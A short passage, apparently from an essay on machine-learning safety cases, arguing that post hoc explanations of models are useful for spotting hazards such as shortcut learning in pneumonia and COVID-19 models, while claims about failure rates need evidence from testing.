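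Developers don't always need a post hoc ranking. The pneumonia researchers could read their model directly, and tests at other hospitals revealed the COVID-19 networks' reliance on shortcuts when published heatmaps had not. A developer who has a readable model of equal accuracy, or who can test at sites where the suspected shortcuts are absent, has less need of a post hoc explanation. A developer without either option should still compute one, because it takes little effort and may suggest a hazard to test. The explanation then belongs in the safety case's branch on identifying hazards, and the claim about how often the system fails needs evidence from tests.
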